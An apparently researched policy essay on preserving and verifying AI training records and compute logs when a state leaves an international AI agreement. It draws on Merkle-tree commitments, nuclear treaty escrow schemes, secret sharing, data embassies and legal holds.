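Suppose a small data center has four servers, and its job log for one hour has an entry for each: A, B, C and D. If the operator committed to the whole log with a single hash, it would have to reveal all four entries to prove one. A *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes with one value at the top, avoids this. The operator builds it from the bottom:

1. It hashes each entry with its random number, which gives h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D).
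2. It joins h(A) to h(B) and hashes the pair, which gives h(AB). It does the same with h(C) and h(D) to get h(CD).
3. It joins h(AB) to h(CD) and hashes the pair. The result is the *root*, and only the root goes to the verifier.

Two years later, the verifier asks what server C was doing. The operator hands over entry C with its random number, along with h(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and compares the outcome with the root it has held since the day of the log. If the operator has changed C, the values won't match unless the operator has found a collision. The verifier learns nothing about the other three servers, because it sees only hashes of their entries.

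Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a register of about a million chips (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a tree of this kind designed for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start, while North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would publish only the root, then reveal the declaration site by site as negotiations advanced.

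The tree is organized by location. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, which makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each point has its own *leaf*, an entry at the bottom of the tree, and the point's coordinates determine the leaf's position. The leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there.

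Only 100 to 200 leaves would describe a site, but the empty ones would let the United States test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf described the site, inspectors could visit later. If it was empty, North Korea would be on record as denying the site, and a special inspection would follow.

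North Korea could also reveal the contents of a single leaf in stages. The outer message for a weapons store contains the facility's type, location and status, along with a hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer message early and hold back the inner one until shortly before an inspection.

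The outer message also contains a random number from the inspectors, which North Korea could not have known in advance. The inspectors therefore know that North Korea computed the commitment after they sent the number and before the commitment reached them.

For regular declarations, the state would add a *digital signature* to each commitment so that it can't disown it later. The state makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Each signature also covers a hash of the previous signed commitment. To change its March declaration after sending April's, the state would have to replace April's and every later one, but the other side already has them.

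*AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a framework that records each update to a language model as an entry linked by hash to the one before. The developer could alter an old entry and recompute all the later ones without detection unless someone outside the company held a recent hash. A broker's audit trail has the same weakness.

Early commitments also benefit honest states. Glaser and Philippe point out in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017) that a state could use such commitments to demonstrate the history of its weapons under a later agreement. Similarly, a state falsely accused after leaving an AI agreement could show that its logs are the ones it had as a member.

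### Warhead passports

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a scheme that tracks individual weapons instead of sites. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that record every movement, repair and change of parts. The owner sends the other side a commitment as soon as an event happens. Each entry is a small Merkle tree with a separate leaf for each field, such as the time, the place and the operation, so the owner can later reveal the place without the time. Another field holds the previous entry's root.

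With each entry, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the event obeyed the treaty's rules. A rule might require a certain rail journey to take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner can't produce the proof and must instead flag and explain the exception.

In Perry and Zhukov's working prototype, a commitment took 157 milliseconds to compute on a rented server. The proof took about 37 minutes to produce, but the other side could check it in less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, the other side would have to store only about 22 gigabytes. Judging by these figures, a similar system could handle a national chip register.

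The method depends on accurate input data. Perry and Zhukov would use the databases in which the United States and Russia already track their own warheads. They argue that neither state would risk keeping false records, since it might lose track of a weapon. This argument is fairly convincing for chip inventories, because a company needs to know where its expensive hardware is. It is much less convincing for job logs, because a data center can run normally with a false log as long as the few people involved know what the servers are really doing.

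### Checkpoints, chip registers and compute logs

| Record | One leaf for each | When to send the root |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run records | File of code, data or settings, and block of a checkpoint | Before the run for code, data order and random seeds, then whenever the developer saves a checkpoint |
| Chip register | Serial number | At each delivery, transfer, repair or destruction |
| Compute logs | Server and hour, including idle hours | Every hour, with a signed summary each day |

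A checkpoint of the 40-billion-parameter model takes up 0.56 terabytes. A processor core that hashes one gigabyte a second could hash it in about nine minutes, and many cores can share the work. Once the verifier has the hashes, the developer can no longer invent a training history to suit a later accusation, because any invented segment would have to begin and end at checkpoints whose hashes it has already handed over. Re-running segments after the state leaves therefore tests the history the developer committed to during the run. Cankaya includes commitments to all checkpoints, and to the training data between them, in a list of rules the United States and China might adopt.

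Commitments add little to chip registers if the verifier already receives the register in readable form, as under the MIRI draft. They would be more useful for military sites, where a state could reveal the number of chips at a site in an outer message and keep the address hidden in an inner one until an inspection.

The position of each leaf should depend on the chip's serial number, just as map coordinates fix positions in the escrow, so that the state can't list the same chip twice. Patton and Podvig's silo list has no such order, so a state with only 100 empty silos could list each one twice to make 200 entries. They guard against this by drawing two entries at each demonstration and checking for a repeat, but that would catch the duplication only about once in 200 demonstrations.

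Compute logs can also use empty leaves. If each server has one leaf for every hour, a site with 1,250 servers needs 30,000 leaves a day. The operator then has to account for every server for every hour, even if only to declare it idle, and can't simply omit a job. The proof for any one entry is 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

The operator still writes the entries. Cankaya would reduce the operator's control over them with network taps that hash all traffic between the monitored servers and the outside. A split optical fiber carries the hashes to both sides, so each receives the same ones and records when they arrive. The operator stores the traffic and must produce any part the verifier later selects. Because the taps work automatically, the operator can't choose which traffic to hash. But the taps wouldn't normally cover the much faster links between chips.

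### Signed logs from the chips themselves

If each chip signed its own activity record, the verifier would have better evidence that the record came from the hardware and wasn't written by a person. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests on-chip meters to track clock cycles or other signs of activity. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a secured chip could eventually support claims about how much computing and data a training run used, how large the model was and how much reinforcement learning it received.

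Some of the parts needed for secure metering already exist. NVIDIA builds secret keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip checks at startup that its basic software has a valid signature. It also has counters for operations, memory use and traffic. But Ansari notes that NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging and that software can access them, so a hostile owner might falsify the readings. The features that could verify a job did not yet work across many chips when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If that work began today, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and late 2034.

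The private key is a serious weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make a chip report a false location, and the same key could sign false activity logs. A departing state keeps its chips and can spend years trying to extract the key in a laboratory. If it succeeded in 2033, it could produce false logs for June 2030 with valid signatures. The verifier could reject them only if it already held the roots from that month, so signatures do not replace commitments.

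Rival states would also have to trust the same chip. Cankaya advises against relying on this because nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Chips should sign roots rather than individual entries, to save storage. One strong quantum-resistant signature takes up about 4,600 bytes, according to figures from the US standards agency NIST (slides by Regenscheid, 2026). If 10,000 chips each signed an entry every minute, the signatures would fill 24 terabytes a year, compared with 17 gigabytes if each chip signed one root a day.

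### What a matching root leaves open

Suppose the suspected data center sent the verifier a root every hour throughout June 2030, and every entry it later opens matches. The verifier then knows that nobody has altered those entries since, but not whether they were true to begin with. If the operator labeled the secret run as customer work at the time, that false entry will match too. The roots are still useful, because the state can't change its story when the verifier obtains an electricity bill or a customer's accounts that contradict it.

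The root also does not show that the log was complete. If the tree has a leaf for each server in each hour, the verifier can detect gaps only for servers it knows about. The tree would not reveal eighty chips in an unregistered building.

A root can't bring back a deleted record either, since nobody can rebuild a 0.56-terabyte checkpoint from 32 bytes. It also doesn't prove the record ever existed. The operator could send 32 random bytes every hour, and nobody could tell them from real roots until someone asked to open an entry. Verifiers should therefore open random entries while the state is still a member. The odds are the same as for false training segments, so 300 random requests would probably expose a state that couldn't open 1% of its entries. Under Cankaya's design, an operator that can't produce a matching record fails the check outright.

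A state might also send different roots to different members and choose later which version to defend. Members can prevent this by exchanging the roots they receive.

### How often to send commitments

The delay between an event and its commitment should be shorter than the time needed to prepare a convincing false entry. Patton and Podvig use similar reasoning for missile silos. They would randomly select the silo a day before the demonstration, which they judge is too little time to remove a missile from it.

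Some AI records take much longer to falsify than others. An operator can relabel a job in seconds, but might need days to produce power readings, traffic totals and invoices that agree with the new label. A false training transcript could take as much computing as the real run. Job logs therefore need the shortest interval before their content is fixed.

With monthly commitments, the operator in the hypothetical case could finish its 17.5-day run, study the power readings and then write a log to fit them. With hourly commitments, it would have to send 420 roots during the run, and commit to the false entries for the first hour before it knew when the job would crash or how much power the job would draw the next day. For a site with 10,000 chips, which could pass the limit in 2.9 days or less, even weekly commitments would come too late.

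Frequent commitments are less effective against a state that plans its deception in advance. It could write a false log months ahead and add the inspectors' random number at the last minute, because the number shows when the commitment was made, not when the log was written. It would be better to use the number to determine what the operator must record. For example, it could be used to pick 20 servers whose power the verifier's own meters would sample in the next minute.

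The numbers can come from a public *randomness beacon*. Institutes in the United States, Chile and Brazil run beacons that publish a 512-bit random number every 30 or 60 seconds. Patton and Podvig suggest the Chilean one as a neutral choice. Its sources of randomness include earthquake sensors and Santiago's public transport.

Hourly commitments also make honest mistakes permanent. The agreement should let operators correct an entry by adding a new one that refers to it, and should specify what they must do when a network failure delays a commitment.

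### If a hash function weakens

A hash function can fail within a retention period of ten years or more. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, as experts had expected for years. Such a collision lets a cheating state prepare two versions of a record before committing to either. Replacing a record that is already fixed is harder, because the new version must match one particular hash. The main danger is therefore that a state's intelligence service secretly finds collisions while the state is still a member.

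Recent events make it harder to assume that today's cryptographic methods will last. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, US agencies announced on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Drafters therefore can't yet tell whether it affects the methods they would choose.

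One precaution is to use longer hashes. The US National Security Agency's approved suite specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512, according to slides by Stern (2026). SHA-384 lengthens the proof for the million-chip register from 640 to 960 bytes, a trivial increase.

Another safeguard is to use two hash functions at once. Perry and Zhukov hash everything with both an American and a Russian standard and join the results, so a cheater would need a collision that works for both. An agreement between the United States and China could pair SHA-384 with SM3, the Chinese standard. The joined hash is binding if either function is sound, but it keeps the records secret only if both are, because the verifier sees both hashes. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that preserve each property as long as one function has it.

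If doubts arise about the hash function, the state can hash the original records again with a new function and send new roots. The verifier should then pick random entries and ask for proofs under both the old root and the new one. This has to happen while the old function is still sound, or the state could change the records during the renewal.

Signatures need renewal too, because once a signature method is broken, a state could disown its old commitments by claiming that someone forged them. Dated copies held by several members would make that claim hard to believe. According to a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, the approved suite also includes two signature methods, LMS and XMSS. Both rely only on hash functions, so they add no new mathematics that could fail. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, urges organizations to keep pace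 with faster developments in cryptography. Software is easy enough to update, but Ansari notes that changing methods built into a chip may require new hardware.

A departing state might refuse to compute new hashes of its records, and the verifier can't compute them alone because it holds only the old hashes. The agreement should therefore require two unrelated hash functions from the first day, and a fresh set of roots before the exit date if the security of either function is in doubt.

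## Who holds the records and who may open them

A matching hash is useful only if the record behind it still exists and the verifier can open it. Both depend on the *custodian*, meaning whoever physically holds the records or the keys to them. A departing state could keep the archive itself, or keep it in a sealed room it controls jointly with foreign inspectors. It could also send an encrypted copy to a third country, or deposit a copy with the international body that runs the agreement.

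### Four places for an archive

| Arrangement | Safety from destruction | Secrecy | Cost | Acceptability to a major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive in the departing state | Poor, since the state can wipe it at any time | Excellent | One copy | High |
| Sealed storage there under joint control | Fair before exit, poor afterwards | Good | One copy, plus guards, seals and cameras at each site | Moderate |
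| Encrypted copy in a third country | Good if the host resists pressure | Good while the encryption holds and the key holders are honest | A second copy, its transfer and rent | Low for weights, moderate for logs |
| Copy with the international body | Good | Depends on the staff and on which members see the files | A second copy and vetted staff | Very low for weights, fairly high for registers |

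Nuclear inspectors already accept the first arrangement for some documents. The model text for safeguards agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, obliges the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to examine the documents on the state's premises, and the state doesn't have to send them anywhere as long as inspectors can easily look at them again. This would suit model weights fairly well while a state is a member, but after exit the state alone would decide whether anyone could look again.

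A sealed room with two locks makes it hard to alter files unnoticed, but it is still on the state's soil, and soldiers could break in without the second key. Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that inspectors used under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to a summary of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency then lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuge production and stocks of enriched uranium. If cameras in an AI archive sent their pictures abroad, the other members would at least know when someone broke in, but they would not get the files back.

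Copies abroad are much safer from the departing state, but they differ in who might read them. The MIRI draft requires that both the United States and China receive everything, so if China left, the United States would already have every readable file China had deposited. The body could hold sensitive files safely only if they were exempt from that rule, or if they were encrypted and the body didn't have the key.

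Cost should rarely decide who holds the records. The full set of checkpoints from the 40-billion-parameter run in the earlier example takes up 560 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line could carry abroad in a little over five days. Storing that second copy could cost several hundred thousand dollars, but the logs and settings take up far less space. A jointly guarded room may be more expensive than it looks, because keeping one guard from each side there around the clock takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks at every site, for perhaps seven years after exit.

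The harder constraint is getting governments to accept the arrangement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, negotiators once failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive verification. Governments might similarly drop a limit on training, or exempt military sites, rather than hand their files to a rival. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the US-China talks on AI safety as vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security, even though those talks involve no archive.

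### What can go abroad

Model weights are the hardest item to place abroad because anyone who obtains them can run the model immediately, without the data, code or chips that trained it. At 2 bytes per parameter, the final weights of the 40-billion-parameter model take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Sending only a sample of checkpoints gives limited protection, since every checkpoint is a complete model and a late one is nearly as good as the last.

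Keeping model weights in a foreign archive would also conflict with the purpose of the agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center, because a verifier can monitor all use of a model only if it knows where every copy is. A foreign archive would create another copy, and if the agreement prohibited the model, the archive could spread it.

Training data is hard to place abroad because it contains other people's secrets, and privacy law may restrict where a company can keep it. One option Baker and colleagues suggest is keeping it encrypted in a secure building in the data owner's jurisdiction. That protects the owner but leaves the data within the departing state's reach.

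Other items are small and reveal much less:

- A year of hourly commitments at 32 bytes each comes to about 280 kilobytes. They disclose nothing about the content.
- A register of 10,000 chips, at 100 bytes a chip, takes up one megabyte. It does disclose where the chips are, which matters most for military sites.
- Hourly power and traffic totals for 1,250 servers come to perhaps 175 megabytes a year. They show when a site was busy but not what its customers asked or how its models work.

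According to War on the Rocks, large data centers and their power supplies are visible anyway, and an agreement could compel the centers to produce usage logs. A state should therefore give its commitments, registers and summaries to the international body throughout its membership, with copies for several members. Full job logs, code and settings could go to a third country in encrypted form. Weights and training data would probably have to stay in a sealed room in the state's own territory unless it trusted the encryption and the people holding the key.

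### Splitting the key

If only one party holds the key to an encrypted archive, that party can read all the records on its own, and nobody can read them if it loses the key. Dividing the key among five holders, so that any three can rebuild it, reduces both risks. Adi Shamir published the standard method for doing this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 12. A program picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 2, and uses them to calculate a share for each holder:

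share = 12 + 5*x* + 2*x*², for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5

The five holders receive 19, 30, 45, 64 and 87. Any three points determine a curve of this type, and the key is the curve's value at *x* = 0. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 19 − 3 × 30 + 45 = 12. Any other three would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

If only the first two holders combine their shares, they can work out that the key equals the third share minus 33, but they don't know the third share, and each possible value would give a different key. Real systems use much longer keys and do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so two shares leave every possible key equally likely. If three holders lose their shares, the remaining two can't recover the key either, and nobody can read the archive again.

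Even a professional association of cryptographers has lost a key this way. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the association had to annul its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key, the system needed all three parts, and one trustee lost his. Turner reports that the association switched to requiring two of the three parts and promised clearer written procedures.

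If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share during the retention period, a three-of-three archive has a 14% chance of becoming unreadable. The chance is 0.7% for two-of-three and about 0.1% for three-of-five. These figures assume the losses are independent, which is optimistic because a war or a shared software fault could affect several holders at once.

Who holds the shares matters as much as how many holders there are. If an archive has *n* shares and opening it takes *t* of them, a group with *t* shares can force it open and a group with *n* − *t* + 1 can keep it shut. In a three-of-five archive, a group needs three shares to do either.

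| Holders and threshold | Can the departing state block an opening? | Can it force one? | Can its rival's side open the archive alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing state, rival, international body, two neutral states; any three | Not alone | Only with two others | No |
| Departing state, two of its allies, rival, international body; any three | Yes, with its allies | Yes, with its allies | No |
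| Rival, two of its allies, international body, one neutral state; any three | No | No | Yes |
| Departing state, rival, international body, two neutral states; any four | Yes, with one other | Only with three others | No |

The first arrangement is the best of these. The international body and the two neutral states can open the archive over the objections of both rivals, and neither rival can open it with only one accomplice. An honest state can also get its records opened to clear its name, even if its own copies are gone and its rival wants the accusation to stand. The four-of-five rule protects secrets better, but it would let a departing state block every request by winning over just one other holder.

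Whoever runs the program that creates the shares will know the whole key, so the holders should generate the key jointly by a method that never assembles it in one place. Each file or week of logs should have its own key, so that opening one power log doesn't also open the training code. The random test openings during membership should also use the shares, to check that they work.

A split key controls who can read the records, but whoever has the disks can still destroy them. The encrypted files should therefore be kept in at least two places outside the departing state.

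### Data embassies and inviolable archives

A government that hosts a foreign archive could seize it, or a local court could order a search. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations prohibits this for an embassy's archives, which are inviolable wherever they are. It is less clear whether a rack of servers in a data center counts as an embassy archive. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia didn't want to be the first country to test the question in court, so it negotiated a separate treaty with Luxembourg for a "data embassy", a server room holding the data that the Estonian government needs to keep running.

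The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) exempts Estonia's data in Luxembourg, and the premises that hold it, from search and seizure. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, though the treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own facilities. Disputes that the two states can't resolve by negotiation go to a panel of three arbitrators.

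Luxembourg's government told its parliament that Estonia's data center there is not legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's own laws supplement the treaty where applicable. Estonia's chief information officer therefore slightly exaggerated in telling Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The arrangement evidently appeals to other governments, since Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

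The treaty under which Luxembourg hosts Estonia's servers is a poor model for a retention duty. It keeps Luxembourg out of the servers and leaves Estonia in control of them, so Estonia could erase them whenever it liked. When the treaty ends, Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's representative. The host of an AI archive would have to refuse any request from the departing state to delete or return the files before the retention period ended.

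The notice period would need to change too. Either country can end the data embassy treaty with 24 months' notice, but training logs may have to stay safe for seven years after exit. The host of an AI archive should be free to withdraw only after another host has received the files and checked them against their hashes. If Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorized representative, the treaty requires it to guard the data like its own archives and release it only to a legal representative. That provision is worth copying almost unchanged, since it would help if a coup or civil war left it unclear who governed the departing state.

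International organizations have similar protection. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations protects all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. The words "held by it" would matter for an AI archive because they include files that a state deposits but still owns. A new AI body would need the same clause in its founding treaty and in an agreement with its host country.

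Inviolability protects files from the host's police, but it doesn't control what the organization's own staff do with them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit military sites and chemical companies, has detailed rules for this in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which limits inspectors to the minimum information they need. Confidential files normally go to headquarters, but plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up at that plant.

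The policy that implements the annex, OPCW (2017), lets each state choose among three levels of secrecy for the documents it provides, but a state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. Staff see a document only if their work requires it, and the system records who opened it and when. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about it. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a document at the highest level, and each copy has a number. The organization also files information on plants under codes so a stolen page doesn't directly identify the site, and the same could be done for chip registers.

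Under OPCW policy, the organization can't lower the classification of a state's document without that state's written consent, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless the state has set an end date. If an AI agreement adopted the same rule, a state that left could keep proof of its violation secret forever. The AI body should be able to publish its conclusion, with the compute totals and dates behind it, whether or not the state agrees.

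### Rules for opening and deleting

In 2007 the United Nations closed UNMOVIC, the commission that had inspected Iraq for banned weapons, and had to decide who could open its files. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) proposed sealing the confidential files for 30 years and the strictly confidential files for 60. Governments and bodies such as the IAEA could ask for earlier access. A three-person committee would consider their reasons, and its recommendation would stand unless a Council member objected.

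An AI agreement could use a similar committee, but the objection rule would let a departing state's ally on the governing council block every request. A better rule would make the committee's decision directly binding on the key holders. The international body, any member and the departing state should have the right to request access.

A request should name the site, the dates and the suspected breach, and include some evidence. In the hypothetical case, the verifier could submit the engineer's account and the electricity company's figures and ask for the logs of June 3 to 20, 2030. If the engineer still has relatives in the country, naming the engineer could put them in danger. The committee should see the evidence in full, while the departing state gets a version without the name. The state can still answer the specific claim about what its servers did in those weeks, though it will object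 that it can't answer an anonymous accusation.

The committee should release only the records needed to settle the matter, starting with the job log for those 18 days. The suspected data center had 2,000 chips in 250 servers, so at one entry per server per hour, that part of the log has 108,000 entries, about 5% of the year's total. If the entries match the power readings and the customers' invoices, the inquiry can end there. If they don't, the committee can release the training code and settings. It should release the weights last, and only for a re-run on trusted machines.

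Representatives of the verifier, the departing state and one neutral key holder should attend each opening of the records, but the departing state shouldn't be able to stop an opening by staying away. Baker and colleagues describe a way for an employee to check a company's declaration. The employee reads it on a computer while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen. The employee can then compare the declaration with what they remember, the verifier learns no secrets, and the employer can't watch which pages the employee reads. A former engineer could check a job log in the same way.

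How much notice the state should get depends on where the archive is. Thirty days would do little harm if the files were abroad, but if they were in a sealed room in the departing state, the state would have a month to destroy them.

Working copies should be destroyed soon after the case ends, perhaps 90 days after the final decision. The OPCW's policy calls for procedures to witness and register the destruction of confidential material, and it requires inspectors to return irrelevant secrets or destroy them under the state's supervision. An AI agreement should add a deadline and a signed certificate for each numbered copy.

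The archive should last until the retention period is over and no dispute is open. The holders would then destroy their shares in front of witnesses. Destroying three of the five shares is enough in principle, but nobody can prove that a holder kept no copy, so all five holders should destroy theirs and the hosts should wipe the disks. The body could keep the commitments and its written decisions, which contain no secrets if it drafted them carefully.

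An AI body should put weights, code and personal data in separate files from the start, so that it can delete them without losing the evidence of how it reached its findings. When UNMOVIC closed, its spokesperson told Arms Control Today that sensitive information was "sprinkled in some way" through most of its papers, which makes it hard to separate what can be released from what can't.

### A rival's spies

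A government might agree to all these rules and still expect its rival to use the archive for espionage. The archive would put in one place, already indexed, records that an intelligence service would otherwise have to steal from many companies.

Iran makes this complaint about nuclear inspections. In September 2026, its official news agency claimed that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had exposed information later used to sabotage nuclear sites (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reports an earlier allegation, from Iranian sources, that Iran's confidential messages to the IAEA had reached Israel. Iran has an obvious motive to discredit the IAEA, whose board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in June 2025. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility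 of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) recounts that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities soon afterwards.

But the IAEA's files are not safe from spies. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025), the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iranian authorities had collected and reviewed highly sensitive agency documents several years earlier. An AI body would probably do no better against the intelligence services of the United States or China.

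The best protection is to give the body little that is worth stealing. Commitments alone would be useless to a thief, and a thief who took the encrypted logs would still need three key shares to read them. Training code also loses value with age, and code from 2030 may be of little use to a leading developer by 2032, when the first request arrives. Weights can stay dangerous for longer, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2030 could still do so years later.

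A rival could still collect three key shares unnoticed, because a spy can copy a share without leaving a trace. The holders can limit this risk by periodically replacing all the shares, since old shares don't work with new ones. A rival could also copy the encrypted files and wait for someone to break the encryption. Neither replacing the shares nor deleting the original archive would prevent that.

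States can also use requests to spy on each other. A rival that asks about one week at one site may learn something even from a refusal, and it could map a military program through a series of requests. The committee can reject vague requests and limit their number, but it can't easily tell a sincere suspicion from a pretext. A major power will probably refuse to send weights abroad until machines exist that both sides trust for re-runs. Until then, a verifier investigating a former member's military laboratory may have only commitments, a chip register and hourly totals to work with.

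## What has to happen between notice and exit

A departing state has its best chance to destroy evidence during the notice period, when it knows it is leaving, still holds most of the records and may soon face no inspectors. This period is also the verifier's last chance to enter the data centers. The MIRI draft requires the state's AI chips to be removed or disabled before exit, so any procedure for saving records has to fit around that work.

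### A twelve-month calendar

In the hypothetical case, the state gives notice on March 1, 2030 and leaves on March 1, 2031. The suspected run takes place from June 3 to 20, 2030, so the procedure has to capture records that don't yet exist when it begins.

| Date | Step | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2030 | A ban on deletion starts automatically | Software keeps deleting old files on schedule | The oldest entry in a log has a later date than before |
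| March 31 | The state files a final declaration of chips and runs, then updates it monthly | It leaves out a site or a run | Earlier registers, sales records or power data don't fit |
| April and May | The verifier compares the declaration and files with earlier commitments | Someone has changed or lost old files | Hashes don't match the roots |
| April to June | The operator copies the records to the custodian | Files arrive incomplete, converted or without keys | The custodian gets different hashes or can't decrypt |
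| July | The custodian tries to read a random sample | Files open only on the operator's own system | The custodian can't read them without help |
| August and September | The verifier interviews record-keepers | The state coaches them or sends substitutes | Answers match word for word, or contradict the logs |
| February 2031 | Both sides sign a list of what exists and what is missing | The state refuses, or describes gaps vaguely | The verifier's own list differs |

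The four months from October to January are for resolving discrepancies and moving chips.

### Stopping deletion on the first day

American courts have a similar rule for companies. A company must stop its ordinary deletion of relevant files once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which lawyers call a *legal hold*. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, explains in its *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019) that the test is objective and depends on whether a reasonable party in the same position would have foreseen the dispute. For a party that plans to sue, the duty begins when it seriously considers suing.

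A government should stop the deletion of training records and compute logs when it begins to think seriously about leaving. Other members can't tell when that happens, so an agreement needs triggers that everyone can see. Formal notice is the clearest, but a withdrawal bill in the legislature or a refusal to admit inspectors could also start the ban on deletion.

The ban on deleting records must not depend on a ruling, as the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in late 2023 shows. OpenAI erased conversations within 30 days after a ChatGPT user deleted them, and it was still doing so when the issue reached the court in January 2025. The magistrate judge at first refused to order wholesale preservation, but on May 13 she ordered the company to save, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).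 If a verifier also needed four months to obtain an order, the ban in the hypothetical case would start around July 1, 2030. If the operator deleted logs after 30 days, the surviving logs would then go back only to the beginning of June.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices and would take months of engineering work. A district judge upheld the order on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The two sides later agreed to end most of OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of September 26. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep what it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

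Both objections are reasonable, and drafters can address them in advance. While the state is still a member, operators should build the switch that stops deletion and inspectors should test it, because an operator that needed months to build one might not finish before the exit date. The domestic statute that accompanies the agreement should let operators keep data that privacy law would otherwise make them erase, provided they store it separately and nobody uses it for anything else.

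A legal hold doesn't have to be perfect, because the federal rules protect a party from sanctions for losing some electronic files if it took reasonable steps to preserve them. The Sedona Conference's commentary lists what makes a hold effective. Staff should get a notice they can understand, with a contact for questions, and confirm that they have read it. The company should suspend automatic deletion, send reminders and check compliance. It may also need to notify contractors, such as the firm that runs its storage. The commentary gives an example of a weak hold, in which a company lawyer has a secretary phone 40 employees, the secretary can't answer their questions, and nobody follows up. It concludes that whether such a hold is good enough depends on the circumstances.

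An AI agreement needs a firmer standard, because there may be no judge to weigh the circumstances. It could give operators two days to turn off automatic deletion and a week to collect written confirmations from every record-keeper and storage contractor. The ban on deletion should also cover overwriting, replacing hourly figures with monthly averages, and discarding encryption keys, since each destroys information without deleting a file.

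The verifier can check the ban with very little access. On the first day, it records the date of the oldest entry in each log and the total number of entries. On later visits, the oldest date should be the same and the total should have grown. If the power log went back to May 2027 when the state gave notice but only to July 2027 a month later, something is still deleting entries.

### From the declaration to the signed list

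Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for the final declaration. According to the OPCW, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives new members the same time to submit their first declarations. A departing state should also already have an up-to-date chip register. The declaration should list every chip, run and archive, along with the software needed to search the archives. Monthly updates are essential because a declaration filed on March 31 can't include a run that starts in June.

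The verifier can compare all the old logs with their commitments. The suspected data center received its chips on May 10, 2027, so by March 1, 2030 it should have sent about 24,600 hourly roots. A trusted machine in a sealed room can hash the whole archive and report only which hours fail to match. A few failures could mean that someone altered those hours. If every file of one type fails, the operator more likely exported the files in a new format, which changes the hash even if the content is the same. Operators should therefore hand over exact copies of the original files.

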